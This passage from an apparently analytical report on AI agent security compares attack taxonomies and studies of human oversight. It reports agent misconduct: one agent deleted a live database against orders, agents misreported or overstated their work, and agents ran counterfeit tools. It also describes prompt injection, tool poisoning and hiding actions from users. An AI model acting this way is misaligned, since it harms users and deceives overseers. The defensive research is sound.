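where B is the agent's earlier belief, O is what its last action returned, G is the user's goal, and f is the language model's reasoning. B′ and I′ are the new belief and intention.

The developers apply this to an incident on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code:

1. The agent reads a public post that contains an attacker's instruction, and forms a belief from it.
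2. It plans to copy a private file into a public comment.
3. The permission system checks whether the agent may read private files and may post public comments. It may do both.
4. The agent posts the comment, and anyone can read the secret.

Each permission was reasonable by itself, but the system had no way to connect the request to post the file with the stranger's text that had prompted it.

B-I-P sorts published attacks and defences by the same stages.

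| Stage | What can go wrong | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The model invents facts, outside text contaminates the context, or ambiguous wording confuses the model | Adding examples of past failures to memory, filtering inputs, rewriting inputs |
| Intention | The agent chooses a malicious tool, or a tool returns harmful text | Detecting unusual tool calls or unusual tool outputs |
| Permission | The system allows an act that exposes secrets, cannot be undone or affects too many other systems | Rules that take trust and risk into account |

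For the permission stage, the survey lists ways to measure risk but no existing defences, which it leaves to policy. The developers see this stage as the most practical place for verifiable checks.

### Trust as a number

B-I-P makes the permission decision by multiplying several trust scores and dividing the product by a risk score. The belief score combines the reliability of the source, the model's certainty, and the consistency of its conclusions across different ways of reasoning about the same question. The intention score combines trust in the tool with the expected safety of what it returns. The risk score is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread.

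One worked example concerns an advertisement with hidden text that asks for a money transfer. The agent reads the text with a certainty of 0.9, but an advertisement gets only 0.1 as a source, so the belief score is 0.09. The intention gets 0.3, because the user was browsing and had not asked to pay anyone. A transfer has the maximum risk of 1, which gives

(0.09 × 0.3) / 1 = 0.027

The action needs at least 1.5 to go ahead automatically, so the system stops and asks the user.

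The other example had no attacker. In December 2025, an AI agent on the Doubao phone reportedly got many users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen. Users had asked it to grab tickets or flash-sale offers, and it tapped the screen so fast that the services treated it as a bot. Under B-I-P, the agent's plan has a ratio of 0.2, below the required 1.2.

The developers chose these numbers by hand, so the examples illustrate the method but don't test it. They also give little evidence of whether the trust scores separate good actions from bad ones. If every trust score runs from 0 to 1, the highest possible ratio is 1 for the advertisement and about 1.1 for the phone, whose risk score was 0.9, so even a completely trustworthy transfer would have failed. This may be intentional, since under a simpler version of the rules every high-risk action goes to a human, even when trust is high.

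### What the permission rule can guarantee

In the simpler version, the software labels each belief with its source, and the agent lists the beliefs behind each plan. The system refuses a high-risk action if any belief on the list has low trust, or if the agent provides no list. If trust is high, a human decides.

This rule does not depend on recognising an attack. It would treat a stranger's command and a stranger's false account number the same way, which makes B-I-P more useful than a classification of suspicious wording.

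The developers prove that under this rule no high-risk action can follow from a plan that cites an untrusted belief. The proof assumes that the agent lists every belief it used. An agent that provides no list is refused, but one that omits only the stranger's email might get its transfer approved. Software could track the email's influence instead of relying on the agent's list, but the developers call tracing information through a neural network an open problem.

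An accurate list could also lead the rule to block legitimate actions. The publisher's agent has to read an email from outside to learn that an invoice exists. If its plan cites that email, the rule blocks the payment even when the invoice is genuine. Strict data tracking had a similar drawback in Choi and colleagues' tests. The publisher could have an ordinary program compare the invoice with the order, and let the plan cite the program's result instead of the email, but someone would have to write such a check for every kind of task.

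B-I-P also explains instruction injection too narrowly. The user's goal G never changes in its equations, so a planted command can divert the agent only by giving it a false belief. This fits an agent that mistakes a stranger's sentence for the manager's, but it fits less well with the model in Russinovich's experiments that apparently recognised text as coming from a tool and obeyed it anyway. The permission rule might still block the resulting action, since it depends on where the sentence came from, but B-I-P would misidentify the cause of the failure.

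### False tool outputs and intermediaries

The following table applies both schemes to attacks on the publisher's agent and its connections.

| Attack | *AI Agent Traps* | B-I-P |
|---|---|---|
| An invisible instruction in the invoice email | Content injection and behavioural control | Belief from an untrusted source |
| Lines in an email that imitate a second email from Norland Paper | No clear class | Belief from an untrusted source, if the software labels the lines correctly |
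| A false account number in the supplier records | Cognitive state, if the records count as a knowledge base | Belief from a trusted source |
| Invented browser tabs, as in ToolJack | Outside the definition | Belief from an unverified source |
| A relay rewrites the model's tool call | Outside the definition | The permission check receives the rewritten call |
| Someone changes a transfer after the permission check | Outside the definition | Outside the model |

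The imitated email is hard to place among the traps because it conceals its origin but contains no command. Semantic manipulation also avoids commands, but it works mainly through tone and framing. The invented tabs in ToolJack don't count as traps because a trap has to be part of a page or other resource, and the pages did not exist. This limit is reasonable because Franklin and colleagues set out to classify hostile content, but a company that used their scheme as a checklist would overlook its relays. The 2024 scheme comes slightly closer, since it mentions that someone could intercept bank details on an unencrypted connection, though only to read them.

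B-I-P places false tool outputs under both belief and intention. Its definition of belief includes what tools return, and the GitHub incident begins with a corrupted belief, but its table of attacks lists harmful tool outputs under intention. These placements are consistent if the intention stage covers what a tool might return when the agent calls it, and the belief stage covers what the tool has already returned.

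B-I-P protects better against intermediaries that tamper with tool results than against those that tamper with tool calls. Under B-I-P, a belief counts as trusted only if the software has verified its source, so ToolJack's unsigned results should not have justified a payment. But a relay that rewrites a tool call could also rewrite the list of beliefs behind it to cite only trusted records. B-I-P also assumes that the action executed after the permission check is the one the system approved. The attack on the Raven II's motor commands broke the same assumption.

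### Attacks that skip a stage

B-I-P presents an attack as a chain, but one part of an agent can fail without the next. In ToolJack, the agent believed the invented pages but refused the commands planted in them. B-I-P's permission rule would probably have let the agent's false summary through to the user, because the strictest checks are for actions such as sending data to outsiders or deleting files. B-I-P relies on a human to approve the riskiest actions, but it includes little about how an attacker could mislead that human with an ordinary report.

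A relay can bypass both belief and intention by replacing a tool call that the model chose for good reasons. The navigational traps in Zhan and colleagues' experiments bypassed belief differently, because an agent could waste tool calls on fake papers without accepting any false claim. Zhan and colleagues treated an AUC above 0.6 as a sign that the traps shared a weakness with false claims, and both scores fell slightly below that threshold.

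These cases make it risky to infer an agent's beliefs from its actions, or to assume that its beliefs are accurate because it refuses planted commands. The parts are still connected, since whatever the model believes at one step remains in the context at the next.

Other taxonomies represent the spread of an attack differently. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 13 types of vulnerability, drawn from 85 papers, into four layers of an agent. It assigns each type to one main layer and marks in its tables any others that the attack may reach. People responsible for a component can use this to see what to look for, which is harder with B-I-P because one incident can run through all its stages. If the attack starts with something the agent reads, B-I-P records the order of events, unlike the labels that Baek and colleagues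 use.

The order matters most when different people guard different stages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that a defence built for one type of attack covers only one part of a longer chain. It also compared five documented attacks with the categories in established security catalogues, and found that attacks with the same label could affect different layers and need entirely different defences.

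## Security catalogues from OWASP, MITRE and NIST

Security teams often describe attacks using terms from a published catalogue, so that suppliers, customers and investigators can compare information. Three bodies publish catalogues that cover agents. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community that lists risks. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, lists the techniques attackers use. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks largely by the attacker's goal.

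### Ten risks from OWASP

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list for 2026 in December 2025. The last column of the table gives the incidents it cites.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objectives | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
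| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with access it should not have | None named |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, plugin or other component is compromised | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Stored falsehoods influence later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None named |
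| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None named |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | None named |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own | Replit |

Each entry is a risk, so it can cover harm that involves no attacker. In the Replit case, for example, a programming agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing.

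A catalogue entry can describe an attack's cause, route or result, so one incident may fit several entries. In the Amazon Q case, someone inserted an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's programming assistant. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the case under tool misuse, the intended result. It would fit equally well under supply chain vulnerabilities, because of how the instruction got in, or under goal hijack, because of its intended effect on the agent.

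OWASP has no separate entry for a false tool output. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the tool misuse entry and includes misuse caused by poisoned inputs. Tool misuse is therefore probably the best entry if a thief changes Norland Paper's account number in the publisher's records and the agent pays the thief. If an instruction in the invoice email makes the agent retrieve the customer list, the incident belongs under goal hijack. If the lookup tool itself is malicious, the incident also belongs under supply chain vulnerabilities.

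More than 100 people contributed to the list over more than a year, according to OWASP (2025). OWASP's GitHub discussion *Update ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication* records part of that work. A volunteer submitted a draft of the communication entry and, at Katz's request, added links to OWASP's earlier lists. The volunteer later added examples of prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent and of agents that collude through hidden messages. An example about shared state was removed to keep the entry focused on communication.

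The list therefore records what experienced people think matters, and an entry's number does not measure how often the problem occurs. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks are not theoretical, but in their announcement they name no incident for four of the ten, including communication between agents and exploitation of human trust.

### Whether the communication entry leaves out tools

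In ToolJack, a Preamble researcher fed an agent invented browser tabs. Preamble argues that OWASP's communication entry covers channels between agents but not the link between an agent and its tools. The entry's title supports this, as do two cases in SecureFlag's *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide based on the OWASP list. In one, an attacker on a company's network alters a message so that a finance agent mistakes it for a request from a planning agent. In the other, a fake agent registers itself in a directory, and other agents send it sensitive messages.

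The boundary is less clear in practice. The security company Aikido's summary of the entry lists the Model Context Protocol, which agents use mainly to reach tools, among the channels. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI07 Explained* includes tool outputs that one agent receives from another. If the publisher replaces its mailbox tool with a second agent that reads the email and passes on a summary, a false account number in that summary falls under communication between agents, although the payment agent reads the same number and makes the same mistake.

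Preamble is right about the entry's main subject, but other parts of the OWASP list cover poisoned inputs and compromised tools, and Preamble's own report maps ToolJack to OWASP's categories. Its complaint is more useful as a point about defences. SecureFlag recommends signatures, timestamps and random numbers for messages between agents. These measures would also help with tool results, but a company that read the entry literally might never apply them there.

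### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is a goal the attacker pursues during an attack, such as initial access, persistence or exfiltration (stealing data), and a technique is a way of achieving it. Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one. According to Vectra AI's *AI agent security*, the August 2026 version of ATLAS contains 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 68 case studies.

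ATLAS has separate entries for attacks that use an agent's own tools to collect documents, find passwords, send data out or destroy files. The theft of the publisher's customer list would count as "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" whether the agent obeyed a planted instruction or a malicious email tool secretly copied the list. The entry covers both an intention attack and an action attack because both move the data out by the same route.

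MITRE works with outside companies and researchers to add entries. Zenity, an agent security company, worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques in 2025, including poisoning an agent's context. Cunningham (2026) describes a later expansion with industry partners, which added techniques, defences, case studies and a filter for maturity. The maturity label shows how strong the evidence for a technique is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

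ATLAS classifies a false tool output in several ways, depending on who or what made it false. The table traces a wrong account number through the publisher's systems. For comparison, the last row shows an action attack in which the agent reads the right number.

| What happens | ATLAS entry | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| A thief changes the number in the supplier records, and an honest tool returns it | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Feasible |
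| The agent reads the number on a website that the thief runs | Drive-by Compromise | Demonstrated |
| Part of a stored document imitates a second document that contains the number | False RAG Entry Injection | Demonstrated |
| The lookup tool is malicious and invents the number | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response | Feasible |
| The agent sends the right number, but the payment tool replaces it | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation | Realized |

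In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents and adds them to the model's context. MITRE's entry for false documents in RAG dates from March 2025 and describes nearly the same technique as agent data injection. A related entry covers attackers who discover which special characters a system uses to separate its documents. MITRE had therefore catalogued the mechanism for document searches before Choi and colleagues showed in 2026 how widely it applies to emails, web pages and code reviews.

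The distinction between tools that retrieve malicious content and tools that are themselves compromised or malicious is recent. Before July 2026, MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covered malicious content on a victim's system where a tool could retrieve it, and its *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covered attackers who compromised benign tools that an agent already used. That month, MITRE extended data poisoning to outside sources connected to a tool, and tool poisoning to tools that were malicious from the start. It also divided tool poisoning by whether the attacker tampers with the tool's description, code or output.

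This distinction is useful after an incident. If the tool accurately returned a false record, the publisher should find out who can edit its supplier records. If the tool generated the false number itself, correcting the records won't help, and the publisher has to remove the tool.

ToolJack fits the revised entries only loosely. "Runtime Response" covers a malicious or compromised tool, but the researcher's program took the place of a browser extension that was itself intact. An analyst could reasonably treat the researcher's program as a malicious tool. The label "feasible" then looks too cautious, since the researcher deceived a product that people were using.

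ATLAS also lists separate techniques for deceiving users. An attacker can have a model add false citations to make an answer look reliable, edit the user's chat history to hide what happened, or instruct an agent not to report what it has done. OWASP would probably put the first under exploitation of human trust. The others depend less on persuasion because they hide information that might have made the user suspicious.

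### NIST and the attacker's aim

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on systems that learn from data. It classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, which includes language models, the attacker's goals are to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information, or get it to do something its developers prohibit.

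A false tool output can serve most of these goals, so its class depends on the attacker's goal. A false account number that sends the publisher's money to a thief violates integrity. A planted instruction to email the customer list compromises privacy. Fake research papers that keep an agent busy until it runs out of tool calls would be an attack on availability. Cisco likewise treats indirect prompt injection as one method with many uses, including fraud, data theft and the spread of malware.

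NIST's scheme describes the method mainly as an attacker capability, the power to change documents or web pages that a model will read at runtime. This description fits false facts and planted instructions equally well. It is a much poorer fit for a relay that rewrites a tool call, because the model has already chosen the call by then and has not itself been attacked.

NIST's work on agents uses the narrower term "agent hijacking". In January 2025, staff at its AI Safety Institute described this as a kind of indirect prompt injection in which malicious instructions in the data an agent reads cause it to take harmful actions. This definition does not cover an agent that sends a payment to a false account number without any instruction to do so.

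The institute's staff tested an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Choi and colleagues later used. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the strongest one the staff developed for this model succeeded 81 percent of the time. Success also varied greatly with the attacker's goal, and the staff recommended reporting results for each goal as well as an average. The model is now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the advice still holds because an average could hide the fact that an agent rarely runs malicious programs but often sends convincing fraudulent emails.

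The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which took part in the Gray Swan competition. That work tests attacks but does not add classes to the taxonomy. A small group of named authors adds new classes in revised editions, on which the public can comment. This probably keeps definitions more consistent than those in a list with a hundred contributors, but a new kind of attack may not be added until the next edition.

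### What overlapping entries are good for

Howard and Longstaff wanted classes that do not overlap. None of these catalogues meets that standard, and the ATLAS file explicitly allows overlap. Its entry on data poisoning states that the same activity "may also constitute" another technique if the content arrives through a public channel such as email.

Overlapping entries suit the way people use a catalogue. Someone checking a new payment agent loses a few minutes if two entries describe the same danger, but may lose a lot of money if no entry describes it. Someone reporting an incident wants to record every step, including how the attacker got in and what the agent then did. If each incident could have only one class, the investigator could record only one of these.

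Suppose three companies report attacks using ATLAS. All three incidents are invented.

| Company | How the text arrived | Effect on the model | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | LLM Prompt Injection | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Bookshop | Drive-by Compromise | LLM Prompt Injection | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
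| Printer | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response | LLM Prompt Injection | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The texts arrived in three different ways, but every attack relied on prompt injection. A defence against it could have stopped all three, while a better email filter would have helped only the publisher. If the companies had assigned each incident a single class, they might have recorded an email attack, a website attack and a tool attack, and missed what the three had in common.

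MITRE (2026) studied attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE matched the attack patterns to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order in which the techniques occurred, and identified chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depended on.

### What they cost in analysis

The same three reports show why a count of labels should not be treated as a count of attacks. The reports have nine labels for three incidents. Exfiltration makes up two of the nine labels (22 percent), but it happened at two of the three companies (67 percent). If a more thorough analyst added data poisoning to the publisher's report, because the mailbox is also a data source, exfiltration would fall to 20 percent of the labels even though the attacks were the same.

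A more serious problem is that some entries combine attacks that need different defences. Data poisoning and "Runtime Response" in ATLAS both cover false information as well as malicious instructions. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, a filter for planted instructions did nothing against planted data. A company that has recorded twenty cases of data poisoning cannot tell from the label whether it needs a better filter for instructions or a second source to check account numbers against.

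The catalogues also disagree about incidents they both cover. OWASP gives the GitHub MCP exploit as its example of a supply chain vulnerability. That attack closely resembled the GitHub incident analysed with the B-I-P model. The tool that fetched the attacker's post worked correctly, so the attack would not be tool poisoning under MITRE's revised wording. Adding the number of supply chain attacks in OWASP reports to the number of poisoned tools in ATLAS reports would combine different kinds of attack.

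The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that the catalogues from OWASP, MITRE and NIST each cover only part of the problem, and offers a broader framework. Cisco has an interest in promoting its own scheme, but its criticism is fair when applied to agents. A company can use the three catalogues together, for example by recording a risk from OWASP, a series of techniques from MITRE's ATLAS and an aim from NIST. Agreement among them is not independent confirmation, because some of the same experts worked on more than one. Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy, also sat on the board that reviewed OWASP's list, and the list's draft entry on communication cites both MITRE and NIST.

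Comparisons over time are difficult too. A June 2026 report that records tool poisoning does not show whether the attacker changed the tool's description, its code or its replies, because MITRE introduced those subdivisions only in July. The wider definition could also make tool poisoning appear to increase in the second half of the year even if attackers did nothing new. To correct for this, an analyst would need the original evidence, including what the tool returned and what the agent did next.

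## People who supervise an agent through its reports

An analyst investigating an incident can ask what the tool returned and what the agent did next, but the publisher's manager normally sees neither. She reads a message saying that Norland Paper has been paid, and uses it to decide whether to give the agent its next job, ask a question or stop it.

### A second loop around the first

The agent's loop of tool calls runs inside a slower loop, in which the manager makes a request, reads the agent's report and chooses her next request. She relies on the report as a surgeon operating by video relies on the picture, so anyone who can influence the report has some influence over what she does.

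A person who supervises an agent through its reports has much less information than the agent does. The agent may read hundreds of tool outputs during a task, while the supervisor gets one message, written by a model whose context may already contain the attacker's text. The message also arrives after the agent has acted, so the supervisor may be able to correct a draft before it goes out but can't reverse a bank transfer. Requests for approval arrive before the action, but an attacker who can shape the report may be able to shape those requests too.

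A supervisor who notices something odd in a report will naturally ask the agent about it, and the agent will check using the same tools. If a thief has changed Norland Paper's account number in the supplier records, the agent will look the number up again, find the same false one and confirm it.

The outer loop can make an attack stronger. Suppose a thief sends an email falsely claiming that Norland Paper has a new bank account, and the agent repeats the claim in its report. The manager believes it and tells the agent to use the new account from now on. The thief's claim then re-enters the agent's context as an instruction from the user, so a defence that checks whether the manager authorised the account will find that she did.

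### What 303 people noticed

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice that an attacker has turned their agent against them. On a platform they built, HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), 303 paid online participants did ordinary work with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Each participant worked through three of nine scenarios, and every scenario included an attack.

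In the recruitment scenario, invisible text in a CV made the agent rank that applicant higher. In the email scenario, a message made the agent send personal data to an outsider and delete the traces. In the travel scenario, the description of a ride-hailing tool made the agent add ten dollars to a competitor's fare. Li and colleagues classify these as attacks on perception, memory and action respectively, based on which part of the agent the user was relying on. The agent followed a planted instruction in all three, so they are intention attacks when classified by effect. The study therefore gives less guidance on attacks that only plant a false fact, such as a wrong account number in a database.

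Participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Both "Yes" and "Unsure" counted as noticing. Each participant saw one of three warnings.

| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder | As an icon and a short text beside every reply | 20.0% |
| Alert | As a dialog box that stopped the work when output was suspicious | 25.0% |

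Far fewer participants could explain what had happened. They correctly identified the attack in 2.7 percent of cases with the notice and apparently in 17.2 percent with the alert, although the paper in one place describes both figures as rates of noticing.

The paper also gives two sets of group sizes. The method section lists 101, 103 and 99 people in the three groups, while the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The tables are probably right, because their group sizes reproduce the paper's overall noticing rate of 14.1 percent, while those in the method section would give 17.8 percent. If so, the groups were not balanced as the method section states, and something other than the warning may have differed between them.

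The rates are probably per task rather than per person. In another table, 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) noticed an attack, which is twice the overall rate. That makes sense if many of them noticed something in only one of their three tasks.

It is hard to say whether the publisher's manager would do better or worse than the participants. They had no money at stake, which may have made them less careful. But they could open the emails, CVs and code, and a questionnaire prompted them to think about anything unusual. The manager has only the report, and nobody asks her afterwards if it seemed odd.

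A more serious gap is that the study had no clean tasks, so we can't tell how often participants would have reported something unusual in normal output. If that rate were 5 percent, most of the 8.6 percent would be noise.

### Warnings and experts

The result for the alert is in some ways the most discouraging. The software interrupted people with a warning that the output was suspicious, but in three-quarters of the tasks they still reported nothing unusual.

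The alert helped much more with web searches and cover letters than with travel and email. Compared with the notice, it raised the rate of noticing from 9.8 to 50 percent for web searches and from 6.3 to 40 percent for cover letters, but only from 7.9 to 15 percent for travel and from 9.3 to 15 percent for email. Li and colleagues suggest that people benefit from an interruption when they can check the output quickly, and guess when checking takes work. That seems plausible, but the researchers did not vary the effort of checking while keeping the task the same. If the group of 60 divided evenly, about 20 people saw each scenario with the alert, so the 15 percent rates for travel and email represent about three people each.

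Participants who missed the attack often trusted agents more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional who missed the attack wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". If the publisher's software displays a warning beside every report, the manager may take it as a sign that somebody is looking after security.

Participants with advanced IT or programming expertise noticed slightly less than the others.

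| Warning | Technical experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

In one programming scenario, the agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1 percent of non-experts. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and attribute it to experts judging the quality of the agent's output while trusting the process that produced it.

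The study gives no statistical test for these differences. Even if each participant's three tasks counted as separate observations, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. A related result on education is firmer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 10.7 percent for people with less education. But having an advanced degree is not the same as knowing about computers. The study is decent evidence that technical expertise gave no protection, but weak evidence that it did harm.

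How often people say they check an AI system's work does not seem to predict whether they notice attacks. Those who said before the study that they often check noticed attacks at almost the same rate as those who said they rarely do (8.26 and 8.22 percent). People who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations noticed attacks 24.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.9 percent. But they rated the output after the task, so noticing the attack may have led them to rate it as inconsistent.

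### What the report leaves the manager believing

How a report goes wrong determines whether a careful reader could have noticed. A report can be sincere but false, meaning that it agrees with everything in the model's context but the context is wrong. It can be deliberately misleading, which here means that the attacker's text caused the model to hide or misstate what the agent did. It can also be true but incomplete. An investigator can tell these cases apart without assuming the model has motives, by comparing the report with the context and the record of tool calls.

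The type of report depends partly on whether the attack changed the agent's perception, its intention or its action.

| Attack on the invoice task | Effect | Report | Does the agent's log expose it? | Other independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief changes the account number in the supplier records | Perception | Sincere but false | No, the log contains the same false number | A call to Norland Paper |
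| The invoice email makes the agent send out the customer list and keep quiet about it | Intention | Deliberately misleading | Yes | The mail server's list of sent messages |
| The same, but with no request for silence | Intention | True but incomplete, if the model mentions only the invoice | Yes | The mail server's list of sent messages |
| The payment tool pays a thief and returns a normal confirmation | Action | Sincere but false | No | The bank statement |
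| The payment tool pays the right account and also copies the company's bank details to an outsider | Action | True but incomplete | No | A record of network traffic |

The log is the software's own record of each tool call and its result. The software keeps it independently of the agent's report, but an attacker's false data can still appear in it. When a false record has misled the agent, the log and the report will agree, so a manager who compares them may be wrongly reassured. Training a model to describe its work faithfully would help with the customer list, but not with the false account number, which the model already reports faithfully.

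Misleading reports are the ones a careful reader has some chance of catching unaided. In the Gray Swan competition, agents that carried out the harmful action quite often revealed it in their final message, even though the attackers were trying to prevent that. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that users could rely on tool logs instead, because in practice the logs are too long and complicated to inspect effectively. That concern is reasonable for someone who wants to check every run, but it applies less to someone looking for one particular thing, such as the addresses to which the agent has sent email.

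It can be hard to tell a misleading report from an incomplete one. If a manager asks only about an invoice, a model that answers only about the invoice has done as she asked. An investigator can sometimes tell which it was by checking whether the planted text asked the model to stay silent. Otherwise, the incident report should record the omission without assigning a cause.

### Correct results from unsafe runs

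Incomplete reports are a particular problem because the work itself may be flawless. OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from documents on the user's own computer. Someone then put a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with the same description and function, but the copy also loaded a program that stole information. A user who checked only whether names had disappeared from the document would have found nothing wrong.

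Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) turned this incident into a test in *SINGED*. An agent gets a harmless request, such as to redact a document or transcribe a recording, and finds three programs described as able to do the job. All three produce the same correct output, but one, the counterfeit, also does something forbidden, such as sending data elsewhere or reading an unrelated file. Its code is open to inspection and contains no instructions to the agent. The researchers ran everything in a sealed environment and recorded what each program did.

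In the first study, four models completed 180 runs and produced the correct output in all of them, including 27 in which they used the counterfeit. All 27 were among the 60 runs in which the counterfeit was listed first, where the agent tended to open only one program. In a later round of 1,500 runs with 20 models, the agents ran the counterfeit in 167 runs and delivered the correct result in all 167.

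These rates do not show how common counterfeits are, because the researchers put one in front of the agent every time. What carries over is a simple argument about evidence. Suppose an evaluator sees only the request, the input and the output, all of which are the same for a safe run and a compromised one. The evaluator may flag a run with any probability q, but q must be the same in both cases. If half of the runs are compromised, the share of correct verdicts is

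½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

which is no better than tossing a coin. It is the same reasoning that made some attacks on a water tank undetectable. If only 2 percent of runs are compromised, the evaluator can be right 98 percent of the time by approving everything, and will then catch none of them.

A written report can contain more than the output does, so the proof does not cover every report. Xu and colleagues scored the files that agents delivered, not their explanations. In the first study's failures, the agent had read the counterfeit's code, including the line that did the damage, before running it. A report that mentioned that line would have given the user a chance to notice the problem. But the models evidently did not treat the line as a reason to stop, and a model that does not identify a line of code as a problem is unlikely to mention it.

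When the counterfeit was first in the list, telling agents to compare all three programs before choosing reduced the number of runs that used it from 27 out of 60 to none. The instruction helped less when the harmful line was in another file that the program loaded. On two new kinds of task it made almost no difference, with 25 failures out of 60, compared with 26 out of 60 under a general instruction to think before choosing.

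Newer models did better, partly because they could choose a safe program instead. Seven of the 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, never used the counterfeit program in the main test, where safe ones were available. When the counterfeit was the only program available, those seven ran it in 55 of 175 cases, including 3 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14 of 25 for Kimi K3. Their results in the main test therefore do not show that they would refuse a bad tool. The publisher's agent has only one payment tool, so it has no safe alternative.

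A counterfeit program is closest to an action attack when classified by its effect. The agent decided to redact a file, but the program that ran also did something else. The user can learn about the extra action only from a record of what the program did, and neither the output nor the agent's list of tool calls contains that record.

### A link in the reply

In some attacks the agent uses its tools properly, but its report causes the harm. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the week's calendar and forbids it to change anything. An outsider has added a link to a meeting's description, presented as preparatory reading. The agent reads the calendar, changes nothing and includes the link in its summary as something to open before the meeting. The user sees a harmless label on a link to an address that belongs to the attacker.

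In this case, the damage begins when the user clicks the link in the agent's summary. The user allowed every tool call, so a permission system has nothing to block, and a reviewer who checks the calls finds only calendar look-ups. The summary is also accurate, since the meeting's description did contain that link.

Attacks of this kind were the easiest in a comparison that Dingeto and Leeney ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

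| What the attacker changes | Scenarios | Success with one text | Success with up to three adapted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link in the reply to the user | 40 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| The content of a message that the agent sends | 34 | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| The recipient of a message that the agent sends | 22 | 22.7% | 45.5% |

The figures are upper bounds because the researchers kept only scenarios in which an attack on this model had already at least partly worked. The researchers work for a vendor, StackOne, and the model is no longer recent. Across the whole benchmark, attack success rates for eight models ranged from 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The test counted an attack as successful once the link appeared in the reply. It did not include people, so it does not show how many would have clicked the link.

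This attack is hard to classify in a scheme that covers only the agent, because the agent kept to its task and used its tools as the user wished. At most, it falsely believed that the link led to real reading material. A scheme that includes the outer loop can easily classify this as a perception attack on the overseer, delivered by the agent.

This can be fixed without requiring her to be more alert. Dingeto and Leeney suggest showing web addresses as plain text so the user can see where a link leads. They also trained a small filter that reads tool outputs before the agent does. On attacks that had worked against Haiku at least once, the filter cut the success rate from 87.1 to 11.0 percent, and it raised no false alarms on 110 harmless outputs. It did somewhat worse on attack texts written by models that had not contributed to its training, detecting 85.5 to 90.0 percent of them.

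### Poor reports without an attacker

Reports can mislead even when nobody has interfered. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI described how two models tried to invent a method for training AI. Both fell far short of a method that people had recently developed, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* covers a similar experiment, in which agents had six days to investigate the central question of an unpublished research paper. The agents ran their drafts through several automated reviewing tools. Their final reports cited the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The human experts rejected both papers, and one said that heavy hedging often obscured what the agents had done.

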